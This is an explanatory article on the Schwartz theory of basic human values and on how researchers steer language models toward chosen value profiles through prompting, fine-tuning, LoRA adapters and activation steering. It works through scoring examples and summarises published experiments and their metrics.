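# Steering language models toward a chosen Schwartz value profile

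## What is a Schwartz value profile, and what does it mean to give one to a language model?

A Schwartz value profile is a set of scores that shows how much priority a person or group gives to each of a fixed list of basic values, such as security, power and benevolence. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out the theory behind the list in 1992 and has refined it since. Social scientists use these profiles to explain attitudes and behavior. More recently, computer scientists have begun to give chosen profiles to language models. They use Schwartz's theory more than any other value theory, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025).

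Researchers give models value profiles for different reasons. Kang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Values to Opinions*, wanted models that could predict how groups of people would answer a survey, because real surveys are slow and expensive. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, wanted models to give advice that fits each user's priorities. Steering is any method that moves a model toward chosen values. The target profile is the one a researcher aims for, and the default profile is the one a model expresses without steering.

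### The ten values and the circle

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. Attitudes and norms, by contrast, usually concern a particular action, object or situation. He derives ten values from three requirements that all people face: biological needs, the need to coordinate with others, and the need of groups to survive. Conformity, for example, comes from the last two, because interactions and groups soon break down if their members act on every hurtful impulse.

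| Higher-order group | Basic value | What it gives priority to | Values in the refined list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern, nature, tolerance |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one knows | Caring, dependability |
| Conservation | Tradition | The customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition |
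| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking expectations | Rules, interpersonal |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and society | Personal, societal |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance, resources |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards | Achievement |
| Between self-enhancement and openness | Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
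| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought, action |

The rows list the values in their order around a circle, so self-direction in the bottom row is next to universalism in the top row. Neighboring values have compatible goals. For example, achievement is next to power because someone who pursues personal success often gains authority over others. Values on opposite sides conflict. Seeking novelty weakens old customs, and trying to get ahead tends to get in the way of helping others. The four higher-order groups in the first column are regions of the circle that form two opposed pairs, self-transcendence against self-enhancement and openness to change against conservation.

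Researchers can test the circle by checking whether an opinion's correlations with the values fall steadily in both directions from the value it correlates with most strongly. Schwartz illustrates this with more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2002–3, who rated the statement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated with universalism and hedonism, while disagreement correlated with conformity and tradition. Profiles appeal to anyone who wants to simulate people largely because ten numbers carry information about opinions on subjects far outside the questionnaire that produced them.

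Schwartz holds that the ten values and their pattern of conflict and compatibility are universal. Samples from 67 nations support the pattern. To check whether the set was complete, researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the survey lacked. The new items all correlated with existing values as expected, so no eleventh value appeared. Individuals differ a good deal in how they rank the ten values, but the average rankings of most societies are rather similar. A model can therefore come fairly close to a country's average just by reproducing the order that most countries share, which makes a national profile an easier target than an individual one.

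Dividing the circle into ten values is a convenience. Schwartz compares the circle to the continuum of colors, which can be divided into any number of bands. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided it into 19 values and found that people in 15 samples from 10 countries (6,059 people) did distinguish them. Most of the new values are subdivisions of an old one, as the last column of the table shows. Two others, face (protecting one's public image) and humility (recognizing one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things), are on the borders between groups. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, found that the questionnaire measured the same 19 values and four groups consistently among 9,590 people in China.

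Splitting a value into narrower ones can matter. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who strongly valued the security of society tended to expect harm from immigration, while the value they placed on personal safety did not predict this expectation. A profile with a single score for security would miss that difference. The order of the values around the circle is less certain than the list itself. In about half of the samples that used the older portrait questionnaire, universalism and benevolence swapped places.

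### From answers to a profile

Researchers usually measure a person's values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Respondents read descriptions of different people, each a sentence or two long, and rate how much each person is like them. One portrait for conformity reads "It is important to her never to annoy anyone". Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the PVQ takes this indirect approach because people can recognize their own values in a comparison with someone else even if they have never put those values into words. The PVQ has versions with 21, 40 and 57 portraits. The 21-portrait version has been part of the European Social Survey since 2002 and has three portraits for universalism and two for each other value. The 57-portrait version has three for each of the 19 values.

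Answers run from 1, "not like me at all", to 6, "very much like me". The survey's data files use the opposite coding, so GESIS's *Human Values Scale (ESS)*, a guide from a German social science institute, recommends inverting the answers before any scoring. To turn the answers into a profile, researchers first average those for the portraits that belong to each value, which gives the raw scores. They then subtract the respondent's average over all the portraits from each raw score, a step called centering.

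Take a cut-down questionnaire with two portraits for each of four values, and two invented respondents, Anna and Ben.

| Value | Anna's answers | Anna, raw | Anna, centered | Ben's answers | Ben, raw | Ben, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6, 5 | 5.5 | +1.0 | 4, 4 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| Self-direction | 5, 5 | 5.0 | +0.5 | 3, 4 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| Security | 4, 5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
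| Power | 3, 3 | 3.0 | −1.5 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Average of all answers | | 4.5 | | | 3.0 | |

Anna's raw scores are a point and a half higher than Ben's on every value because she more readily says that a portrait is like her, but their priorities are identical. Comparing their raw scores can therefore be misleading. Ben's 4.0 for benevolence is lower than Anna's 4.5 for security, although benevolence comes first for him and security is only middling for her. Centering removes this difference in how people use the scale. GESIS recommends it for comparing the priorities of people or groups, reasoning that attitudes and behavior depend on how important opposing values are relative to each other. Raw scores are still the right input for some other analyses, such as studies of how the values relate to one another.

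Two or three answers per value give only a rough measurement. Schwartz reports that the average reliability of the ten scores is 0.57 for the 21-portrait version and 0.77 for the 57-portrait version. Reliability here measures how well the portraits for one value agree, with a maximum of 1. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, earlier tests on the 21-portrait data could separate only seven values and did not establish that national averages are comparable even for those. If a steered model misses its target by a little, the miss may be smaller than the error in the target. The survey has since replaced the scale with one that has fewer and shorter items and gives scores for both the 10 and the 19 values. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) describe the new scale, which came into use with the 2025–26 round, in *Revision and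 Cross-Cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-Completion Modes*.

### What researchers ask a model to match

Papers on steering often use "values" to mean different things when they speak of giving them to a model. The simplest target is one dominant value. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) begin a prompt with "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and add Schwartz's description of that value. The prompt does not specify the other nine values. If the model has learned the human pattern from its training text, values near power on Schwartz's circle, such as achievement, should be high, and opposing values, such as universalism, should be low. Yehudai and colleagues cite human studies in which up to 53% of individuals had no single dominant value, so they tried several ways of combining their prompted models into a simulated population.

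A second approach changes one value in the model's default profile and tries to hold the rest constant. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) first had each model rate 594 short statements about the ten values to find its default ratings. They then built training data that gave every statement for one value the lowest rating, 1, and kept the model's own ratings for all the others. This suits an experiment because any later change in behavior is easier to trace to that value, but it fits Schwartz's theory less well, since opposing values in people tend to move against each other. Centering the scores also shifts the other nine values, even though no answer about them has changed. If each value has the same number of portraits and one raw score falls by three points, the overall average falls by 0.3, so each of the other nine values rises by 0.3 after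 centering.

The most demanding target is a full profile, with a score for every value. Kang and colleagues computed the profiles of 54,763 respondents from 28 European countries, sorted them into 100 clusters of similar people and averaged each cluster. Adding 28 national averages gave 128 target profiles, with raw scores from 1 to 6. Poole and Jahanbakhsh instead used the profiles of individuals, each with 19 centered scores. They collected 57-portrait questionnaires from 959 people in the United States and tested their methods on 152 of them, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. For each question, however, their system steers toward only two of the 19 values, chosen from the whole profile because they are both relevant to the question and important to the user.

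A profile of either kind can only describe a language model's output, because Schwartz grounds values in the needs of bodies and communities, and a model has neither. A high PVQ score for security describes a pattern in the model's questionnaire answers, and that pattern may not appear when the model writes an argument or gives advice. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* notes that questionnaire answers often differ from what a model expresses in such tasks. A ranking alone may also not be enough to make a profile human-like. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) treats the correlations between values as arguably the most important test, because a model can match the average human ranking while answering questions about the same value inconsistently.

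### How steering works

Developers usually build a chat model in stages. They first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then train it on examples of good conversations. After that, they use ratings or comparisons of its answers to make the answers people prefer more likely. This training produces a fixed set of weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) object in *Model vs. User* that this process combines many people's preferences into one fixed objective, although people differ in their values and the same person may weigh them differently from one conversation to the next. Steering is meant to shift the model's behavior after this training.

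Prompting steers a model without changing its weights. A prompt is text that the model receives before it answers, and a value prompt tells it which values to hold or express. It may name a single value, as in Yehudai and colleagues' experiments, or list a score and a definition for all ten values, as in one of the baselines that Kang and colleagues tested. Prompting needs no training and no access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial systems that users can reach only over the internet.

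Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on examples of the desired output. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, each example consists of a survey question, a statement and the number the model should give. Kang and colleagues' value injection method also fine-tunes the model, on arguments as well as survey-style answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains on pairs of answers to the same input, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. It uses an unchanged copy of the original model as a reference to keep the new version from changing too much. To lower a value with DPO, Nie and colleagues marked a statement opposing the value as preferred and one affirming it as rejected.

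Both kinds of training can change all of a model's weights, but research on values mostly uses LoRA adapters, which take fewer resources to train. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction that the model adds to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the steered model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, a common size in smaller models, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If the shared inner dimension of $B$ and $A$ is 8, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments, the correction holds about 65,500. Adapters are therefore small enough to store one for each value or target group and swap them in and out. LoRA is used together with SFT or DPO, which still defines what the training rewards, while LoRA determines which numbers the training may change.

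Activation steering alters neither the prompt nor the weights. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which it passes to the next layer. To build a steering vector, Liscio and colleagues collect the activations for texts labeled with one value and for texts labeled with an opposing value, average each set and subtract one average from the other. While the model writes, they add the vector $a$ to the activations $h$ at a chosen layer:

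$$h' = h + \alpha a$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes toward the opposing value. Large values of $\alpha$ damage the text, so Liscio and colleagues report results for the smallest value that had a clear effect.

### Two ways to score the result

The first common score, which Kang and colleagues call normalized mean squared error, measures distance from the target. They rescale both the target scores and the model's scores to run from 0 to 1, take the difference for each value, square it and average the squares. On the six-point scale, rescaling means subtracting 1 and dividing by 5. Suppose the target for tradition is 4.2 and the model's answers average 3.2. These rescale to 0.64 and 0.44, so the difference is 0.20 and the squared error is 0.04. A miss of one point on the questionnaire therefore gives a squared error of 0.04, and a miss of two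 points gives 0.16, which is four times as large.

These errors look small, but they are good evidence of successful steering only if they are clearly lower than the error a model would get by giving every portrait the same answer. One of Kang and colleagues' target groups scores 4.2 for tradition, 3.4 for stimulation, 3.1 for security, and between 2.1 and 2.9 for the other seven values. A model that answered 3 to every portrait would express no priorities, yet its error against this group would be only about 0.016, because most of the group's scores are close to 3.

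Rank correlation asks instead whether the values come in the right order. It runs from 1, for the same order, through 0, for no relation, to −1, for the reverse order. If there are $n$ values and no ties, and $d$ is the difference between a value's rank in the target and its rank in the model's output, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Anna ranks benevolence first, followed by self-direction, security and power. A model that swaps the first two gets a correlation of 0.8 with her ranking. The flat model gets no score because it ranks all four values equally.

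The two scores can give very different results. If Anna's raw profile is the target and a model answers exactly as Ben did, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, but the squared error is 0.09, worse than if the model missed every value by one point. Which score to use depends on the purpose. Reproducing survey answers requires the right numbers, while the right order may be enough for advice that respects Anna's priorities.

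Poole and Jahanbakhsh point out that rank correlation can give the same score to a response that strongly favors the user's top value and one that barely favors it. They therefore also report Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how the total emphasis is distributed over the values. Kang and colleagues compute a model's profile from its answers to the PVQ, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh use a second language model as a judge to rate how strongly each piece of advice expresses each value, and they correlate only the values that bear on the question. The correlation is coarser when there are fewer values. Swapping two adjacent values in an otherwise matching ranking lowers it by 0.2 when there are four values and by about 0.01 when there are ten, so a correlation of 0.8 can reflect a single swap among four values but much more disorder among ten.

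## How far can a prompt set a model's values?

A short prompt can make one value prominent in a model's answers, and neighboring values on Schwartz's circle usually become more prominent too. Prompts are much less precise for setting a value to a particular strength or combining values that rarely go together.

### Ways to write a value prompt

Some value prompts describe the values a model should express, while others show examples and leave the model to infer them. The wordings below follow those in published experiments.

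| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a person who greatly values security," then a description of security |
| Numerical scores | "Security: 6. Power: 2," with an explanation of the scale |
| Labels and definitions | "Strongly prioritizes security," with a definition, and so on for the other values |
| Worked examples | Answers or conversations that express the value, ahead of the actual question |

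Yehudai and colleagues put a persona like this before every task. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares the values a model expresses when prompted with those it expresses by default. One of its prompts defines a single value and gives it a score of 6 out of 6. Another shows a survey question about whether the model prioritizes the value, already answered "Strongly agree". Poole and Jahanbakhsh wrote out a user's whole profile in one of their baselines, with a definition and a priority label for each of the 19 values. They also tried listing only the values relevant to the question.

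A completed questionnaire can also serve as a worked example. Yehudai and colleagues showed models a PVQ that a value-prompted model had filled in, then gave them questionnaires about behavior such as donating to charity. They correlated the links between values and behavior in the models' answers with the links found in human studies. Averaged over seven models, the correlation was 0.59 with the persona prompt, 0.42 with the completed questionnaire and 0.56 with both. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well with the questionnaire (0.68) as with the persona (0.66), but Qwen3-235B dropped from 0.56 with the persona to 0.17 with the questionnaire. Some models make little use of a completed questionnaire, even though it contains far more information about a profile than a sentence about one value does.

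### What naming one value does to the others

In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues asked whether the answers a model gives within one conversation could plausibly come from one person. They presented all 57 portraits of the PVQ at once to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Gemma 2, and compared five prompts:

- The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions.
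- The value anchor added "Answer as a person that is" and a phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws". The phrases came from a different value survey, so the prompt did not repeat the portraits.
- The demographic prompt gave a random age, gender, occupation and hobby.
- The persona prompt used a character sketch of two or three sentences that the model itself had written.
- The names prompt gave only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Lopez".

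They ran each prompt 300 times at each of two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words). They then compared the answers with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

Most prompts produced roughly the human ranking of the values. With the value anchor, the rank correlation with the human average was between 0.75 and 0.85. The clearest failure was GPT-4 with the basic prompt, which ranked obeying rules first and caring for people close to oneself 18th. People rank these values 16th and first, respectively.

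To test whether the values also related to each other as they do in humans, the researchers calculated how the 19 values correlated across the conversations. They then used multidimensional scaling to turn the correlations into a map that places strongly correlated values close together. On the map of human answers, the values form a circle. The researchers rotated and shifted each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then added up the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps. A lower total means a more human-like structure.

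| Prompt | Total squared distance from the human map, across models and temperatures |
|---|---|
| Basic | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Demographic | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Names | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Persona | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.10 to 0.23 |

The value anchor fit best in almost every comparison, though the persona prompt tied with it for GPT-4 and the demographic prompt did slightly better for the larger Gemma model. Rozen and colleagues traced the effect to the way a single anchor changes the other scores. The anchored value gets the highest score, its neighbors on the circle score nearly as high, and in five of the six models the scores decrease steadily toward the opposite side. The prompt mentions only one value, so the rest of the pattern must come from training, although the experiment could not show which stage produced it.

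This comparison somewhat favors the value anchor, because correlations depend on differences between conversations and the basic prompt is the same every time. At temperature zero, some of the larger Gemma model's scores did not vary, so their correlations could not be computed. The anchor creates the differences the map depends on by making each simulated person extreme on one value. But variety alone does not explain the result, since names, personas and demographic details also vary between conversations, and the scores they produce usually fit the human map less well.

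### Does the value appear in conversation?

Those results concern questionnaire answers. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, tested whether a value in the prompt also appears in ordinary dialogue. They had Wizard-Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model, write the next turn in 1,000 everyday conversations. The baseline prompt asked for a short response. The value prompt named one of Schwartz's ten values and asked for a short response "that aligns with the value". They repeated the test for each value.

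A separate classifier then checked whether the value was present at the end of the conversation before and after the model's reply. There are four possible outcomes: the reply can gain the value ($G$), retain it ($R$), lose it ($L$) or leave it absent ($N$). The score counts them as follows:

$$S = G + R - L - 0.5N$$

The penalty for an absent value is only half a point because some conversations offer little opportunity to express it. To make values comparable, Abbo and Belpaeme rescale $S$ so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best.

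For example, the classifier found self-direction in 310 of the 1,000 conversations at the start. With the baseline prompt, the replies gained it 175 times, retained it 192 times, lost it 118 times and left it absent 515 times, so $S$ is −8.5. The lowest possible $S$ is −655, from losing all 310 and gaining none, and the highest is 1,000. On the rescaled range, −8.5 becomes 0.39. With the value prompt, gains rose to 550, losses fell to 18, and the rescaled score was 0.85.

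Averaged over the ten values, the score rose from 0.57 to 0.83. In simpler terms, the chosen value was present after 82% of replies, up from 55%. Self-direction improved most, by 0.46, and conformity least, by 0.10 (from 0.44 to 0.54). Universalism had little room to improve because it already scored 0.81 with the baseline prompt.

The classifier makes many mistakes. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1, was 0.66 overall. Self-direction, the value that improved most, had the lowest score of the ten at 0.50, so the largest improvement is also the least reliably measured. The classifier only answers yes or no, so it does not measure how strongly a reply expresses a value. Abbo and Belpaeme also chose a version of the model without safety training, because that training might interfere with the test, so a commercial model might respond less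 readily to the prompt.

### Can a prompt set the strength of a value?

A value profile specifies how strongly a model should hold each value, so a useful prompt would have to be able to make a model value power, for example, either slightly or strongly. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) added four levels to the value anchor: "strongly values" (+2), "slightly values" (+1), "slightly rejects" (−1) and "strongly rejects" (−2). They tested these levels on ten models, most of them released in 2025, using 500 questions and 32 values. Twelve of the values came from Schwartz's theory, and the rest from theories of moral foundations, duties and rights.

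They first needed a reliable way to measure strength. When they had several models rate the same texts from −10 to 10, the models disagreed 48% of the time about whether a text supported or opposed the value. Comparisons were more stable, so Kim and colleagues built a collection of reference texts whose strength they had estimated from many such comparisons. To score a new reply, a model judge ranks it among five reference texts, and repeats this three times with different references. A statistical model called Plackett–Luce converts the rankings into a score. It gives each text $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that the chance of that text coming first in its group is

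$$P(i\ \text{first}) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

The same rule then selects the second text from those that remain, and so on. The strengths of the reference texts are fixed, so the method only has to estimate the strength of the reply. It picks the number that makes the observed rankings most likely. A reply that always ranks between references at 3 and 7 gets a score between 3 and 7. In a check with human readers, the method agreed with 85% of their choices about which of two texts expressed a value more strongly.

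Kim and colleagues report the steering effect as the score with the prompt minus the score without it. The effect varied by model and by value. Scores for Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted a lot in both directions, while Qwen3 and gpt-oss followed instructions to value something but only weakly followed instructions to reject it. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed on values such as benevolence, even at −2. Across models, hedonism was easy to raise but hard to lower, conformity hardly changed either way, and security mostly fell because its default score was already high. An instruction to value something "slightly" therefore has no fixed effect, and a researcher who wants particular scores has to measure how each model responds to each level for each value.

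An unchanged score can also have different causes, which the average shift alone doesn't distinguish. In one test, the prompt described a person who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them and asked whether that person would donate to charity or keep the money for a luxury. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to play the role. Phi-4 answered but proposed splitting the money, describing this as a balance between altruism and personal fulfillment. Across the experiment, refusals were most common at −2, and Claude refused far more often than Phi-4 on benevolence and universalism.

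### Asking for several values at once

When a prompt targets two compatible values, such as benevolence and universalism, the effects roughly add up. Asking for one strongly and the other slightly shifts them in about that proportion. When the values are opposed, the prompt tends to shift one much more than the other. When Kim and colleagues told models to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, one of the two often fell sharply while the other changed little or rose slightly.

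They then set five values at once (one at +2, two at +1, one at −1 and one at −2) and rotated which value got which level. The result depended mostly on which value was at +2. Negative instructions usually weakened a value without making the model oppose it. When universalism was at +2 and benevolence at −2, for example, benevolence ended up near neutral. Conformity could fall even when they prompted for slightly more of it, if universalism was at +2.

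Rozen and colleagues' experiment helps explain this. Prompting a model to raise one value also raises its neighbors and lowers its opposites, so a single-value prompt produces human-like answers. The same tendency makes it harder to match a target profile that departs from the usual pattern, as many individual profiles do. A prompt can list five separate levels, but the resulting values are not independent of each other.

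A full profile in the prompt can still contain useful information. Kim and colleagues tested this on a task they call behavior prediction, although it involves predicting a group's most common answer to US opinion survey questions. They used 5% of the data to build value profiles for 22 demographic groups, put each profile in a prompt and compared the predictions with those from a prompt that only named the group.

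| Model | Accuracy with group name | Accuracy with Schwartz profile | Accuracy with profile of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 56.5% | 58.6% | 59.1% |
| Phi-4 | 53.2% | 57.8% | 56.3% |
| GLM-4 | 57.5% | 58.2% | 59.4% |

The largest improvement was for religious groups with Phi-4, from 44.5% to 58.9%. With GLM-4, however, the Schwartz profile lowered accuracy for four of the eight types of group, including regions and levels of education. The profiles came from the groups' own survey answers, which the comparison prompt did not have. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this extra information rather than from Schwartz's theory in particular. Duties come from a different theory and gave similar results, which supports this explanation.

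### Searching for a better instruction

If a model neglects some of the values in a prompt, rewording the prompt might help. *PICACO* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for a better wording. The method starts with an ordinary instruction and 50 sample questions, and alternates between two steps for up to ten rounds. First, the model answers the questions under the current instruction, and the method keeps the ten best answers to each question. Then the method generates new instructions and selects the one under which the model would be most likely to produce those answers.

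To choose the best answers, the method uses a score that rewards an answer $y$ to a question $x$ for expressing every target value $v_k$ and penalizes it for copying:

$$\beta\sum_k \log q(v_k \mid x,y) - \log q(s \mid x,y)$$

Here $q(v_k \mid x,y)$ is a second model's estimate of how well the answer expresses the value, and $q(s \mid x,y)$ measures how much the answer copies from $s$, a set of texts that illustrate the values. The number $\beta$ sets how much the values count relative to the copying. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so the score favors a balance among the values. An answer with estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 for two values has a product of 0.09, while an answer with 0.5 for both has a product of 0.25, although both average 0.5. Jiang and colleagues derive the score from total correlation, a quantity in information theory. In their version, it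 is the sum of what the answer reveals about each value separately, minus what it reveals about the whole set.

The experiments covered two sets of four Schwartz values. One, labelled Confucianism, contains benevolence, conformity, tradition and security. The other, labelled modern liberalism, contains universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation. GPT-4o rated the answers to 800 new questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The comparisons included URIAL, a hand-written instruction with worked examples, and OPRO, another automatic search for instructions.

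| Prompt | GPT-3.5, Confucianism | GPT-3.5, liberalism | Llama 3.1 8B, Confucianism | Llama 3.1 8B, liberalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.41 | 2.66 | 3.29 | 2.67 |
| Plain value instruction | 3.31 | 2.73 | 3.16 | 2.65 |
| URIAL | 3.62 | 3.03 | 3.53 | 3.03 |
| OPRO | 3.71 | 2.96 | 3.44 | 2.93 |
| PICACO | 3.79 | 3.14 | 3.47 | 2.99 |

A plain instruction to follow four values had almost no effect, and for Confucianism it was slightly worse than no instruction. PICACO scored highest with GPT-3.5, but URIAL, a hand-written prompt with examples, did better with Llama. URIAL was less dependable on unfamiliar tasks. On 72 questions from another benchmark, which included creative writing and replies to online threads, it scored 2.65 and 2.73 with GPT-3.5, well below the scores for the question alone (3.49 and 3.21). PICACO's instructions improved those scores slightly, to 3.60 and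 3.32.

Some of the difficulty may be specific to the older, weaker models in the table, and newer models may need less help with wording. The plain instruction worked much better with o4-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, although PICACO still did better than the plain instruction.

Both sets of values are also relatively easy targets. Each consists of four consecutive values on Schwartz's circle, so raising one should help raise the others. Jiang and colleagues tried directly conflicting pairs, such as tradition and hedonism, only in a few illustrative cases. Their method is also designed to express every listed value as fully as possible, so it does not address how to give them different strengths.

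Jiang and colleagues found another problem that affects any automatic score for values. Some answers scored highly although they only named the target values, added a few generic remarks and had little to do with the question. They therefore reduced the scores of irrelevant answers. Abbo and Belpaeme's score has no such correction, so their results may include replies that name a value but are not otherwise influenced by it.

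### Low cost and the risk of exaggeration

Prompting needs no training and no access to a model's internals, and deleting the prompt restores the default profile. Abbo and Belpaeme add that a prompt can change whenever the participants in a conversation do. PICACO's search takes more computation, but it runs only once for each set of values because the finished instruction works for any question.

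The effect can also wear off. Kim and colleagues gave two models a benevolence prompt at the start of a conversation and then asked 100 questions without repeating it. The models' answers drifted back toward neutral, slightly faster when the prompt had told them to reject benevolence. Users may therefore need to repeat the prompt regularly in a long conversation.

A more serious concern is that prompted values may be exaggerated. Someone who cares strongly about their own interests still has other concerns, but a model playing that role can become a caricature. In the charity example, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote "My well-being comes first, last, and always." The prompt had asked for a strong rejection of other people's well-being, which partly explains the response. When Kim and colleagues replaced the explicit instruction with three short texts that the user had supposedly written or agreed with,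 the largest shifts became smaller, and values that had hardly moved before moved a little more.

Models also exaggerate without a value prompt. In Rozen and colleagues' data, people score dominance over others 1.40 points below their own average. At temperature zero, the six models scored it 1.72 to 2.30 points below average with the value anchor and 2.39 to 2.98 points below with only a name. These averages combine conversations with many different anchors, so they do not show how extreme a model becomes on the one value its prompt mentions. Measuring that would require comparing the model's score with those of people who rank that value first, which none of these experiments did.

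When a model gives advice, a prompt's effect can be too weak to count as exaggeration. Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 51 people to rate how strongly answers expressed particular values on a six-point scale. Prompting for two values raised their average rating from 4.44 to 4.62, and the ratings of other values barely changed. The researchers prompted the model for recommendations that fit a user's priorities, while in the charity prompt the model had to play a person with an extreme attitude. Role-play seems more likely to produce caricatures, but milder wording or examples of a user's opinions can reduce them with almost no drawbacks.

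## How is a whole value profile trained into a model?

Training can set a specific score for every value, the task at which prompts are least precise. In 2023, Kang and colleagues introduced the value injection method, to their knowledge the first attempt to train a full set of human values into a language model. They used LLaMA-7B, a small open model from that year, and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of 128 target profiles. Each profile averaged the values of either a cluster of similar Europeans or a whole country. A trained model doesn't need its profile in the prompt.

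### Turning ten numbers into training examples

The method needs text that it can connect to each value, so it uses Touché23-ValueEval, a collection of more than 8,000 short arguments about public issues. Each argument has a conclusion, such as "We should abandon the use of school uniform", a stance for or against it, and a premise that gives the reason. Labels show which of Schwartz's values the premise expresses. One argument against uniforms, that many parents can't afford them, is labeled security.

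Training uses the same arguments for every target profile and changes only the answers that the model learns to give. In the first training task, argument generation, the method looks up the target score of each value that an argument expresses and takes the lowest. The model learns to write "I would say" before the argument if that score is at least 3, and "I would not say" if it is lower. Kang and colleagues reason that people are unlikely to make an argument that appeals to something they care little about.

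In their sample profile, the group scores 4.2 for tradition, 3.4 for stimulation, 3.1 for security, 2.9 for conformity, 2.8 for power, 2.7 for both hedonism and universalism, 2.3 for achievement, and 2.1 for both benevolence and self-direction.

| Values the argument expresses | Target scores | Lowest score | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 3.1 | 3.1 | "I would say" |
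| Tradition and security | 4.2 and 3.1 | 3.1 | "I would say" |
| Tradition and benevolence | 4.2 and 2.1 | 2.1 | "I would not say" |
| Conformity and universalism | 2.9 and 2.7 | 2.7 | "I would not say" |

This rule discards most of the profile. Tradition scores more than a point above security, but the rule treats them the same because both reach 3. Any other profile in which the same three values reach 3 would produce the same training examples. The rule also uses raw scores, so its results depend on how high people tend to rate values in general. Anna and Ben, the invented respondents with identical priorities, would get different models. Anna's lowest score is 3.0, for power, so her model would learn to make arguments for all four of her values. Ben's model would learn to reject any argument that appeals to power, which he scores at 1.5. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the best threshold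 may depend on the profile.

The second task, question answering, uses numbers again. The prompt contains an argument, presented as a statement, and a question about how well it describes "you" on the PVQ's scale from 1 to 6. The model learns to output a value, its importance and the matching rating. For tradition in the sample profile, a typical answer would be "Because I think tradition is somewhat important to me, my answer is 4."

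Ratings are whole numbers but most target scores are not, so the method rounds at random. For a target score $s$, the rating is

$$r = \lfloor s \rfloor + b$$

where $\lfloor s \rfloor$ is $s$ rounded down, and $b$ is 1 with a probability equal to the fractional part of $s$ and 0 otherwise. A score of 4.2 becomes 4 in 80% of cases and 5 in the other 20%, so the ratings average 4.2 over many examples. Ordinary rounding would give six of the ten values in the sample profile the same rating of 3.

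An argument that expresses two values produces two training examples, often with different ratings for the same statement. For example, one argument defending the Olympic Games as a bond of friendship between nations is labeled with both benevolence and universalism. With the sample profile, the rating is usually 2 when the answer names benevolence and 3 when it names universalism. The model therefore has to learn which values a statement involves and what rating goes with each.

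### Does the profile get into the model?

Kang and colleagues first gave the trained models the 40-portrait PVQ and compared the resulting profiles with the targets. They also trained two versions on one task each to measure how much each task contributed. The prompted models received the ten target scores in the prompt, with or without a definition of each value. The last column of the table gives the error in points on the six-point scale, calculated as 5 times the square root of the error.

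| Model | Normalized squared error | Typical miss in points |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, prompt with scores | 0.196 | 2.2 |
| LLaMA, prompt with scores and definitions | 0.189 | 2.2 |
| ChatGPT, prompt with scores and definitions | 0.146 | 1.9 |
| LLaMA, trained on argument generation only | 0.182 | 2.1 |
| LLaMA, trained on question answering only | 0.053 | 1.2 |
| LLaMA, trained on both tasks | 0.034 | 0.9 |

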